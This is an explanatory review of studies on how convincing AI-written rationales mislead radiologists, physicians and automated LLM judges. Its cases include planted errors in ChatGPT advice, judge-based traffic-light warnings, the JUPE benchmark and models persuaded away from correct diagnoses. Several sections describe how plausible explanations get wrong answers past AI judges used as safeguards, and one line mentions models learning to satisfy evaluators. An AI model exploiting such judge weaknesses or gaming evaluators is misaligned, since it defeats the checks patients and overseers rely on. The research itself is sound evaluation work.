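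In one published case, a model gave the wrong diagnosis for a 50-year-old woman with a lump that doctors could feel at the front of her chest wall. It suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive soft-tissue cancer, but she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, which usually grows slowly and which surgery can often cure. The model's rationale scored four out of five. It described a well-defined nodule that crossed the lining of the lung and the space between two ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Four of the five readers who saw the suggestion accepted it.

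The features in that rationale fit either tumour, and pathologists normally need a tissue sample to tell the two apart. The rationale gave good reasons to think the woman had a tumour of this general kind, but poor reasons to choose sarcoma over the alternative. The tidy paragraph about the clot left out a finding that contradicted the diagnosis. Some of the four readers may already have chosen sarcoma in the first session, in which case the model confirmed their mistake instead of causing it.

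In a second published case, the same kind of persuasion helped. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and was short of breath, and three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with a rationale that scored five out of five. All five readers then gave the right answer.

### Why the better rationales may not be to blame

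The quality of the rationales was measured after the models wrote them, not assigned in advance, so anything that makes a wrong diagnosis easier to argue for could also make it harder to reject. The sarcoma, for example, resembles the true diagnosis closely enough for a model to write a convincing case for it and for a radiologist to choose it without reading the rationale.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose readers see 200 wrong suggestions and ignore the rationales. Half the suggestions are near misses, which readers accept 60% of the time, and half are far from the truth, which they accept 30% of the time. The model writes good rationales for 80 of the near misses but only 20 of the others. Readers would then accept 54% of the wrong suggestions with good rationales and 36% of those with poor ones, an odds ratio of about 2.1. This is larger than the odds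 ratio Song and colleagues found, even though the rationales had no effect on readers.

The two set-ups could add to the problem. If five readers saw each case in each set-up, as the two published cases suggest, the readers saw about 120 wrong suggestions from GPT-5 and 365 from GPT-4o. GPT-5 probably failed mostly on hard cases, with explanations that were still well argued. GPT-4o also failed on easy ones, where a radiologist could see the mistake. Adjusting statistically for the set-up and the difficulty of each case would reduce this bias but not remove it entirely, because no measure of difficulty is perfect.

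Some of the effect still probably comes from the rationales. Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray results also suggest this, though those researchers did not assign the quality of explanations separately from the case either. Researchers could settle the question by giving half the readers the strong rationale for sarcoma and the other half a weaker one for the same diagnosis.

### What expertise changed

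Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Song and colleagues conclude that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but incorrect rationales. This is better evidence of protection than the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, because Song and colleagues directly counted how often readers accepted the model's wrong answers. But they had only ten readers, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference.

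The result also has a simpler explanation. Experts more often know the right answer already and reject a wrong suggestion because it disagrees with that answer. A good argument may still affect them as much as it affects others. Multiplying the two odds ratios gives 0.92 (1.71 × 0.54), so a reader one step higher in expertise who reads a rationale one point better has about the same odds of being misled as the less expert reader with the original rationale. To show that experts resist good arguments, a study would need to find that rationale quality raised acceptance less among experts than among others.

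They did find such a difference for the model's confidence. High model confidence was associated with good use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), presumably because the model was more often right when it was confident, and this association was weaker among experts. That is reassuring about the confidence of these two models, at least on teaching cases, but it may not hold for other models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 newer models on 200 radiology cases. The best came close to radiologists in accuracy, but on the main score, which deducted points for confident mistakes, the best model got 758 out of 2,000 and the radiologists got 988.7. GPT-4o's 27% is therefore a poor guide to how often current models are wrong, but current models still make confident wrong diagnoses.

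RT Medical recommends that radiologists record their own diagnosis before consulting a model, because confident readers were less easily misled. All ten readers had already diagnosed every case without help, so the study cannot show whether diagnosing first protects anyone.

Expertise can also affect the advice itself. In another report by AuntMinnie, 12 doctors read 40 brain MRI scans and described what they saw, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. The model's accuracy depended closely on the quality of those descriptions. An inexperienced doctor may therefore get worse advice and be less able to recognise that it is wrong. Song and colleagues' better set-up avoided this problem because radiologists had written the descriptions for everyone.

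### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A trial in Lahore, Pakistan, assigned wrong advice at random. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases (vignettes). For each one, they could choose whether to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use their usual reference sources.

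Half the physicians received the recommendations as the model had written them, and the other half received them with errors planted in three of the six. The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted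 errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages include the three vignettes whose advice was the same in both groups. If the group with planted errors also scored about 85% on those, it scored about 62% on the three with errors. The loss on a case with wrong advice would then be roughly twice the reported average loss. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), as one would expect if the errors lowered the scores on some answers and not others.

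Random assignment makes this good evidence that the content of the advice changed physicians' conclusions. It is weaker evidence that wrong advice is worse than none, because no group worked without the model. If physicians would have scored 75% on the three cases unaided, the planted errors lowered scores by 13 points and correct advice raised them by 10. If they would have scored 62% unaided, the errors did no harm. Some harm seems likely, though its size is unknown, because confidently worded advice gives a doctor a reason to stop looking.

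The trial also provides little evidence about whether the training worked, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or no worse. The trial does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training that included how to check a model's output.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of writing quality, because ChatGPT wrote the text in both groups and the versions differed in what they recommended, not in how well they read.

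Physicians can also underuse a good model. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of GPT-4 in which physicians with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have scored much higher by following the model more often. A remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious would therefore prevent some errors but also lead them to reject some good advice. A better remedy would help them direct their suspicion at the advice that is wrong.

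### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, again trained in using AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two warnings: ChatGPT's overall accuracy on medical tests, and a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

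The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups could read the same recommendations, so the difference must come from the warnings and not from the writing or the diagnosis. The true gain could be small, given the low end of the interval.

The two warnings should work differently. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can shift a physician's overall threshold for accepting advice but cannot help identify which recommendations are wrong. The case-specific light could help physicians tell wrong advice from right, provided that it turns red more often when the advice is wrong. Because the same group received both warnings, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

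The gain is also an average over all six vignettes, half of which had errors, so it could overstate the benefit in clinics where errors are rarer. In a hypothetical example, if the warnings raised scores by 20 points on the cases with errors but lowered them by 5 on the others, the average gain in the trial would be 7.5 points. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, the same warnings would lower the average score by 2.5 points. However, the warnings may have done no harm on the cases without errors.

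### Who checks the checker

Three language models, each from a different company, acted as automated judges, and their average confidence in the recommendation determined the colour of the light. The plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three models gave a rating of 100%, and orange otherwise.

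One doubtful judge is enough to prevent a green light, but a red light is harder to trigger. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and two judges rate a convincing but wrong explanation at 95%, the third would have to rate it below 80% to turn the light red. If the third rated it at 85%, the average would be about 92% and the physician would see orange, the same colour as for a good recommendation that the judges rated highly but not perfectly.

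GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the judges. This matters less when a researcher has planted the error, because the model is checking a claim it did not make. When the model makes the error itself, it may repeat it as a judge. The other two models might make the same error, since companies train their models on much of the same text. The trial therefore tested the warning on planted errors, which were probably easier for the judges to catch than the errors a model would make in a clinic.

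Automated judges are a useful safeguard only to the extent that they can spot a wrong diagnosis despite a well-written explanation. If the explanation can mislead them too, the physician and the safeguard can fail on the same case. For the man with the torn aorta, if the well-written paragraph misled all three judges, the emergency doctor would see an orange or green light and might be less likely to order the scan than with no light at all.

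In a Korean study, 20 radiologists and trainees reviewed 1,284 AI-written flashcards for teaching radiology, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in August 2026. About 1.0% of the cards that had passed an automated check still contained errors, above the researchers' limit of 0.3%. Reviewers who also saw the AI's feedback found more errors than those who did not. The researchers think that disagreeing with the feedback made people look again. An imperfect automated judge can therefore be useful to someone who treats its verdict as a reason to check, though checking a flashcard takes much less work than assessing a patient.

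### Errors left in drafted messages

The physicians in Lahore had to produce a diagnosis, but many doctors now use AI text for a more routine task, answering patients' messages. Software drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it or sends it unchanged. More than 100 health systems already use AI for this, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated the task with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each reviewed 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

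PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. In a survey afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use.

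The misspelled drug name suggests that physicians missed errors because they were not reading closely, rather than because the prose was good. Most of them missed it, although a misspelling is a flaw in the writing and no argument in the draft could have persuaded them that it was correct. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, and the researchers suggest that a run of good drafts made people less vigilant.

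The child's case is closer to the paragraph about the clot. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which seems sensible unless the reader notices the signs of diabetes it ignores. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission. To catch it, a physician had to think of a diagnosis that was not in the draft, so checking each sentence would not have been enough.

No group answered the same messages without drafts, so the study cannot show how many errors the AI caused. A hurried physician writing from scratch might also have mistaken the child's illness for a virus, and one with outdated knowledge might have given the same vaccine advice. But few would have misspelled the drug's name exactly as the draft did. The clearest finding is that physician review removed only about a third of the faulty drafts, a poor result for a safeguard that health systems rely on.

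Drafts can also be more readable without being more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises another simulation, in which health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 as more readable and empathetic than ten by doctors, but no more or less accurate. Twenty replies are too few to rule out a real difference in accuracy, but the result fits the concern that readers cannot use the quality of a model's writing to judge whether the content is right.

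### Messages sent to real patients

Much less is known about errors that go uncorrected in routine care. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending.

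This looks more reassuring than Biro and colleagues' simulation, in which more than a third of physicians sent faulty drafts unchanged. Doctors in a clinic, unlike those in the simulation, can ignore drafts they dislike, and they know that a real patient will read the reply. Either difference could make routine care safer than the simulation suggests. But they also have less time, and the pilots took place when drafts were often poor. As drafts improve, clinicians may use more of them and check each one less.

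Frequent editing is also weak evidence that clinicians removed errors. The pilots commonly measured the length of messages and how much text clinicians changed. A doctor who rewrites the greeting and shortens the last paragraph would count as having edited heavily, even if the message still misses a blood clot. Correcting one letter in a drug's name would count as almost no editing.

Other field research has looked mainly at clinicians' time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing could take up some of that time. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that drafts could add to the editing work. Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* quotes one of the researchers saying that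 AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". That is the right worry, but time savings and the amount of editing don't measure how often patients received wrong advice.

To find out, researchers could take a random sample of messages that clinicians had sent, some drafted by AI and some not, and ask other physicians to check each one against the patient's record without knowing how it was written. They could then follow the patients to see whether any had been harmed. Researchers have already run tests of this kind on AI that reads images. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that counted both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared between screening rounds. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women without an increase in cancers between rounds. That system flagged suspicious images and did not argue for a diagnosis in prose,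 so its success does not carry over to written advice.

Routine use of AI may also weaken the expertise that seemed to protect Song and colleagues' readers. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted AI, and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, doctors who have worked with a good model for years may be less able to recognise when it is wrong.

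## Controlled experiments on automated judges

The three models behind the Lahore traffic light were automated judges. To set one up, a developer gives a language model an instruction, a question and a candidate answer, often with its explanation. Some judges also receive the patient's notes or scan, a marking scheme or the reference answer. The judge returns a verdict such as "correct", a score, or a choice between two answers.

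Judging a diagnosis is fairly easy with the reference answer. For the man with the torn aorta, the judge would only need to recognize that a clot in the coronary artery and a tear in the aorta are different diagnoses. Without the reference answer, it has to work out from the case whether the diagnosis is right, so a plausible explanation has more chance to mislead it. A judge used as a safeguard in a clinic never has the reference answer, because nobody knows the right diagnosis yet.

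Developers estimate a system's accuracy from the share of its answers that the judge accepts. They can also train the system using the judge's score as the reward, in place of a human rating. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that include reasons, the system will learn to supply reasons whether or not its diagnoses improve, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to satisfy human evaluators.

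Researchers noticed early that judges respond to more than correctness. According to Cai and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. In 2024, Raina and colleagues showed that stock phrases unrelated to the question could raise an answer's score. Newer judges have similar weaknesses. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. Hwang and colleagues found in 2025 that persuasive language raised the scores of wrong solutions, and Tu and colleagues found in 2026 that fluent reasoning could mislead even strong judges.

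### The same answer with and without reasons

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) to measure how much an explanation changes a judge's verdict when nothing else changes. They took questions about images from six public datasets: two of medical images, two of charts, and two of pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of the questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and wrote several explanations of 80 to 100 words for each answer.

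Fourteen judges then saw each image, question and answer, either with no explanation or with one of these:

- A plain explanation. The prompt told GPT-5.4 mini to explain why this was the answer, as if it had reached it itself, and not to invent visual details.
- A step-by-step explanation, which the model had written while answering the question.
- A persuasive explanation. The model rewrote its reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.

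The judges had no access to the reference answer. Each assigned one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the two "correct" labels as acceptance. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| | No explanation | Plain | Step by step | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

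A plain explanation alone reduced the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, and called it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Verdicts also vary for trivial reasons, but generic text with no real argument in it produced these reversals only 10% and 7% of the time.

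The judges also accepted more correct answers, so the main change was in their acceptance threshold. It fell by 0.39 with plain explanations and 0.45 with step-by-step ones, and both falls were statistically reliable. Average discrimination (d′) rose by less than 0.1, which could be chance. With plain explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.16 to +0.26, so the experiment can't exclude a modest loss or gain. The averages in the table imply a d′ of only about 0.5 without any explanation, so discrimination had little room to fall.

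The judges' accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. But a developer who used the judges' acceptance rate to estimate GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy would have arrived at about 67% without explanations and 78% with plain ones, when the model was right on only 47% of the questions.

The effect may be larger in ordinary use, because chatbots usually write the diagnosis and the reasons as one passage. In a follow-up with six of the judges, a plain explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14 points out of 100 when the answer and explanation were separate, and by 23 points when the researchers merged them into a single response.

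### The medical questions

Judges rejected 36.5% of the wrong medical answers when the answers had no explanation and 27.1% when they had a plain one. The rate was similar for step-by-step explanations (25.1%) and persuasive ones (26.1%). The published percentages imply that this part of the benchmark had 47 wrong answers and 30 correct ones. Each question was about a single image, such as an X-ray, so answering it was simpler than diagnosing a patient from a full set of notes.

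Two groups of judges performed very differently, which the overall average does not show. Eight were fairly small open models, which anyone can download, and six were proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. Averaging the published results within each group gives the following rates of rejecting wrong answers.

| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, all questions | 46.1% | 25.0% |
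| Open models, medical questions | 40.4% | 21.8% |
| Proprietary models, all questions | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| Proprietary models, medical questions | 31.2% | 34.1% |

On the medical questions, the open models account for the whole fall in the share of wrong answers rejected. The proprietary models rejected slightly more wrong answers with a plain explanation than without one, and about the same share with the other two kinds. With 47 wrong answers, a difference of three points could easily be chance. Across all the questions, four of the six proprietary models became more lenient, by 4 to 13 points depending on the explanation, but the other two pulled the group's average rejection rate back up.

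JUPE is therefore weak evidence that explanations mislead the better commercial judges about medical images. Those judges still performed poorly, accepting about two thirds of the wrong medical answers with or without an explanation.

### Empty text, borrowed text and rhetoric

Two control texts help show what the judges were responding to. One was a generic template that would fit any question, beginning "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors". Although it sounds like reasoning, it made the judges slightly stricter, raising the threshold by 0.08. This small shift may be because the template ends by claiming only "moderate confidence".

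The mismatched control was a step-by-step explanation taken from another question in the same domain. When judges were shown it, they rejected 74.5% of the wrong answers but also 54.0% of the correct ones, and the threshold rose by 0.95. Human raters scored these explanations 4.1 out of 5 for readability, not far below the 4.7 to 4.8 they gave the plausible ones. So fairly well-written text had the opposite effect when it did not support the answer.

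This suggests that judges respond mainly to the reasons and much less to the prose. Although the evidence concerns machines, it is some of the best on that question for any kind of reader. But a judge may also have taken an explanation of the wrong chart as a sign that the whole response was faulty. The missing test, as with clinicians, would present the same reasons for the same wrong answer in both good and bad prose.

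The results for the persuasive explanations were consistent with this. Three language models rated the amount of rhetoric in each text from 1 to 5. Plain explanations averaged 1.5, and the averages for the persuasive techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric had no correlation with how much a technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and packing the text with information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

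The most likely reason is that all the versions made the same case. The rewriting prompt required GPT-5.4 mini to keep the original evidence and stay within 100 words, so a threatening version offered about as much support for the answer as a neutral one. If judges respond to that support, the versions should work about equally well. Many of the techniques also rely on human motives, such as wanting to return a favour, that an automated judge may not have.

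The differences between techniques look mostly like noise. Judges disagreed about which techniques worked, and the ranking changed a lot depending on whether GPT-5.4 mini could see the image while rewriting.

However, the rhetoric was mild. One printed example appeals to "the same straightforward standard everyone would agree on" for reading a chart, but is otherwise close to the plain version. Stronger rhetoric might have worked better, or it might have backfired, as Marusich and colleagues' most persuasive style may have done with human readers.

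### Two judges that did not become more lenient

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain one. Its threshold rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with each of the three supporting explanations, and by about the same amount with the generic template. So adding text made the model slightly stricter, and good reasons had no further effect.

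Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge without an explanation, but not because it knew more of the answers. When the models answered the questions themselves, it got 65.0% right and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash got 73.9%, yet Flash became more lenient when shown explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been the most resistant proprietary judge because it did more reasoning before answering. Cai and colleagues set every model to its lowest level of reasoning, which was none for the GPT models, "minimal" for the other Gemini models and "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

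OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, rejected more of the wrong answers with a plain explanation (38.5% against 28.1%) and fewer of the correct ones (16.7% against 22.6%), so its d′ rose by 0.50. This improvement isn't enough to show that Luna checked the reasons, because its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the generic template, which contained none.

Luna had started close to chance, with a d′ of about 0.2. There were fewer than 100 answers of each kind, so some of Luna's improvement could be luck.

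Luna did become more lenient on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with a plain explanation and to 69.2% with a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of its starting rate of 92.5%. Of the two exceptions, only Gemini seems truly resistant to the explanations.

### Hard questions and little reasoning

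A judge that accepts 58% of wrong answers before seeing any explanation is a poor judge, so the results may not fully apply to better ones.

The choice of questions is part of the reason. Cai and colleagues gave their questions to GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and kept only those it answered correctly and did not flag as ambiguous or faulty. As a judge without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered only 58.9% of these correctly, and the 14 judges averaged 52.1%. JUPE mostly shows how judges behave on questions that need more reasoning than their settings allowed. Some developers do run judges without reasoning because it is cheap.

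GPT-5.4 mini was also judging its own answers. When its wrong answers came without an explanation, it rejected only 17.7% of them, the lowest rate of any judge. GPT-5.1 also judged its own answers in the traffic-light trial. A few of the reference answers may also be wrong. Human raters checked a sample of 59 and agreed with 93% of them.

Two further tests suggest that the effect is not confined to hard questions. In the first, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini make up wrong answers to 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and about 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered every question correctly, approved 14% of the wrong answers that had no explanation and about 20% of those that had one.

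The second test used the everyday scenes, with explanations written by Grok 4.6, a different company's model. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. Drawing a red box around the object named in the wrong answer lowered the rate further, to 50.3%. Visual evidence therefore does not always help a reader catch mistakes, although Kayser and colleagues had found that a heat map reduced clinicians' overreliance on text. Their heat maps showed what had influenced the classifier, whereas the box marked whichever object the answer named.

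The open models did worse here too, losing 20 points on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Luna each lost about 4 or less. A plausible explanation seems to affect better judges less, though these are only three models from two companies.

It is less clear whether more reasoning would fix the weaker judges. When six open models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, a plain explanation still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 when they answered immediately. Reasoning first also raised their ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation.

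Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges. With no image to check against, the judges accepted 40% of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 63% when there was a plain one. A judge that receives a summary of a case instead of the scan or the full notes may be similarly unable to check an explanation.

### Warnings and solving the problem first

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to be careful. Cai and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the instructions of ten judges and tested the judges with persuasive explanations.

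| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, usual instructions | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "Be conservative in accepting" | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

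Warning judges about the explanation had almost no effect. Telling them to be conservative worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 percentage points lost to the explanations. Cai and colleagues describe this as a 25% improvement, which is correct relative to 24.4% but makes the gain sound larger than it is.

Two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, produced about three quarters of that gain. Each model's rejection rate rose by over 20 points for wrong answers and by about 15 points for correct ones. The other eight judges improved by an average of 2 points. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ is about 0.5 in every row, so the instruction made judges stricter without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

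The judges were told to solve the problem first, but they did not really get to do so. This approach sounds more promising because it resembles asking a doctor for a diagnosis before showing the advice. However, the instruction to determine their own answer was followed by one to output only a letter for their verdict. With reasoning at its lowest setting, most judges had nowhere to work out an answer, and they could already see the candidate answer and its explanation.

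A fairer test would be to ask the judge for its own answer in a separate request, without showing it the candidate answer, and then compare the two. The judges answered 93% of the easy questions correctly, so this comparison would have rejected at least 93% of the wrong answers to those questions, instead of 77%. On the hard questions, it would also reject many correct answers, because the judges' own answers were wrong about half the time. The method makes most sense when the judge is better at diagnosis than the system it is checking.

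### False advice in discharge notes and on Reddit

JUPE's judges had an image to check, but the Mount Sinai study of false health claims (Omar and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026) used only text. According to Science-Based Medicine, the researchers asked each model whether it considered a statement medically correct and, separately, whether the text contained made-up content or a logical fallacy.

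Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the 20 models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% when the claim was in a hospital discharge note and 9% when it came from Reddit. Press coverage, such as Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), took this to mean that models defer to official-looking text.

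The comparison would support that reading if the same claims had appeared in both formats. Open Source For You reports that they did, but the claims differ in Mount Sinai's own account. The researchers invented the false recommendations in the discharge notes, while the Reddit items were common health myths that people had posted.

One of the altered notes advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. A model's training data probably includes many corrections of popular myths, but is unlikely to include a refutation of this advice, which also appears among accurate details about a patient. The invented claims could therefore have been harder to spot in any format, so the 38-point gap cannot be attributed to style. To isolate style, the researchers would also have to put the cold milk advice in a Reddit post and some of the myths in discharge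 notes.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, said that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. That goes beyond the evidence, because the study included no correct advice for comparison.

In a better-controlled part of the study, the researchers added logical fallacies to a prompt, keeping the false claim the same and changing only the argument for it. According to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, models often spotted the falsehood more readily when a fallacious argument came with it. Only two kinds of argument made models more likely to accept the claim: attributing it to an authority, such as a senior doctor, and warning of a chain of events that would end in disaster.

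This seems to conflict with JUPE, where almost any supporting text helped a wrong answer. But JUPE's explanations described the image and gave reasons a careful person might give. A bad argument may help a model detect that something is wrong. If so, a coherent explanation of a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a crude attempt to persuade, which fits the evidence on rhetoric.

### When a clinician argues with the model

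People who use models in clinics will also argue with them. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a clinician tells a model that it is wrong, with and without giving reasons. They used 308 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases, roughly as hard as those in the later US medical licensing examinations.

GPT-4o first answered each question, getting 216 right and 92 wrong. It then received a message saying its answer was wrong and proposing another option. When GPT-4o had been right, the message proposed one of the four wrong options, with each option tested in a separate trial. When it had been wrong, the message proposed the correct option. Some messages also included a rationale for the proposed option.

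| What the message contained | Right answers changed to the wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Suggestion from a senior clinician | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Suggestion with a rationale | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o almost never abandoned a right answer when given a suggestion without a rationale, but it did so nearly a third of the time when the suggestion included one. The rationale had far more effect than the rank of the person making the suggestion. If a model had correctly raised the possibility of a torn aorta, an emergency doctor who replied with the tidy paragraph about the clot might have led it to abandon the right diagnosis.

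Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o responds to convincing support without reliably judging whether it is correct. But the model adopted 93.5% of correct suggestions that came with a rationale and 31.2% of wrong ones, which suggests it could tell them apart fairly well. When suggestions came without a rationale, it kept most of its own mistakes.

By a rough calculation, considering clinicians' reasons would improve GPT-4o's overall accuracy as long as the clinicians were right more than about 44% of the time. This assumes that clinicians are equally likely to be right whether GPT-4o is right or wrong, which is optimistic because hard cases are often hard for everyone.

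The correct and wrong rationales also came from different sources. The correct ones were the reference explanations supplied with the questions. The researchers generated the wrong ones by telling GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asking it for a detailed justification. GPT-4o was therefore reading arguments written in its own style and from its own knowledge, which may have made them unusually convincing to it. But the difference in quality between the two sources may have helped it reject some of the wrong ones.

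The experiment didn't test a generic or mismatched rationale, so it can't separate the effect of the clinician's reasons from the effect of the explanation's length. JUPE's controls suggest that the effect came mostly from the reasons.

Unsupported claims of a different kind also swayed GPT-4o. When three physicians unanimously proposed a particular wrong answer, it abandoned 22.0% of its correct answers. Adding that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer cut this to 0.7%, although the model never saw the guideline. Here the added claim supported the correct answer, but a clinician who misremembered a guideline could presumably lead the model to a wrong one.

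The comparison with and without a rationale covers only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and there is reason to think it was unusually easy to sway. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 published hospital cases, with some models run at several levels of reasoning, for 21 versions in all. Each version diagnosed each case first without help, then again after reading the thoughts of a clinician who had missed the true diagnosis.

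The misleading input made the models less likely to include the correct diagnosis in their list, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 points with more, which supports the suspicion that JUPE's low reasoning settings made its judges easier to mislead. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost only a few points at any setting.

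Lopez and colleagues did not compare a wrong suggestion with and without a rationale, so nobody has yet repeated Zhu and colleagues' main comparison on a model that reasons at length. They did find a prompt that worked better than JUPE's warnings. When the prompt explicitly signalled that the clinician was uncertain, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input.

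## Automated judges checked against physicians' verdicts

Every question in JUPE had a known answer, so the researchers could grade the judges without asking a doctor. Longer clinical text has no complete answer key, because its quality depends partly on considerations such as whether the writer considered other diagnoses. Researchers therefore have physicians score the same text and compare the judge's scores with theirs. Some judges pass nearly everything that physicians fail, while others agree closely with physicians. The difference seems to depend largely on what researchers ask the judge to do.

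### Clear answers to cases with few clues

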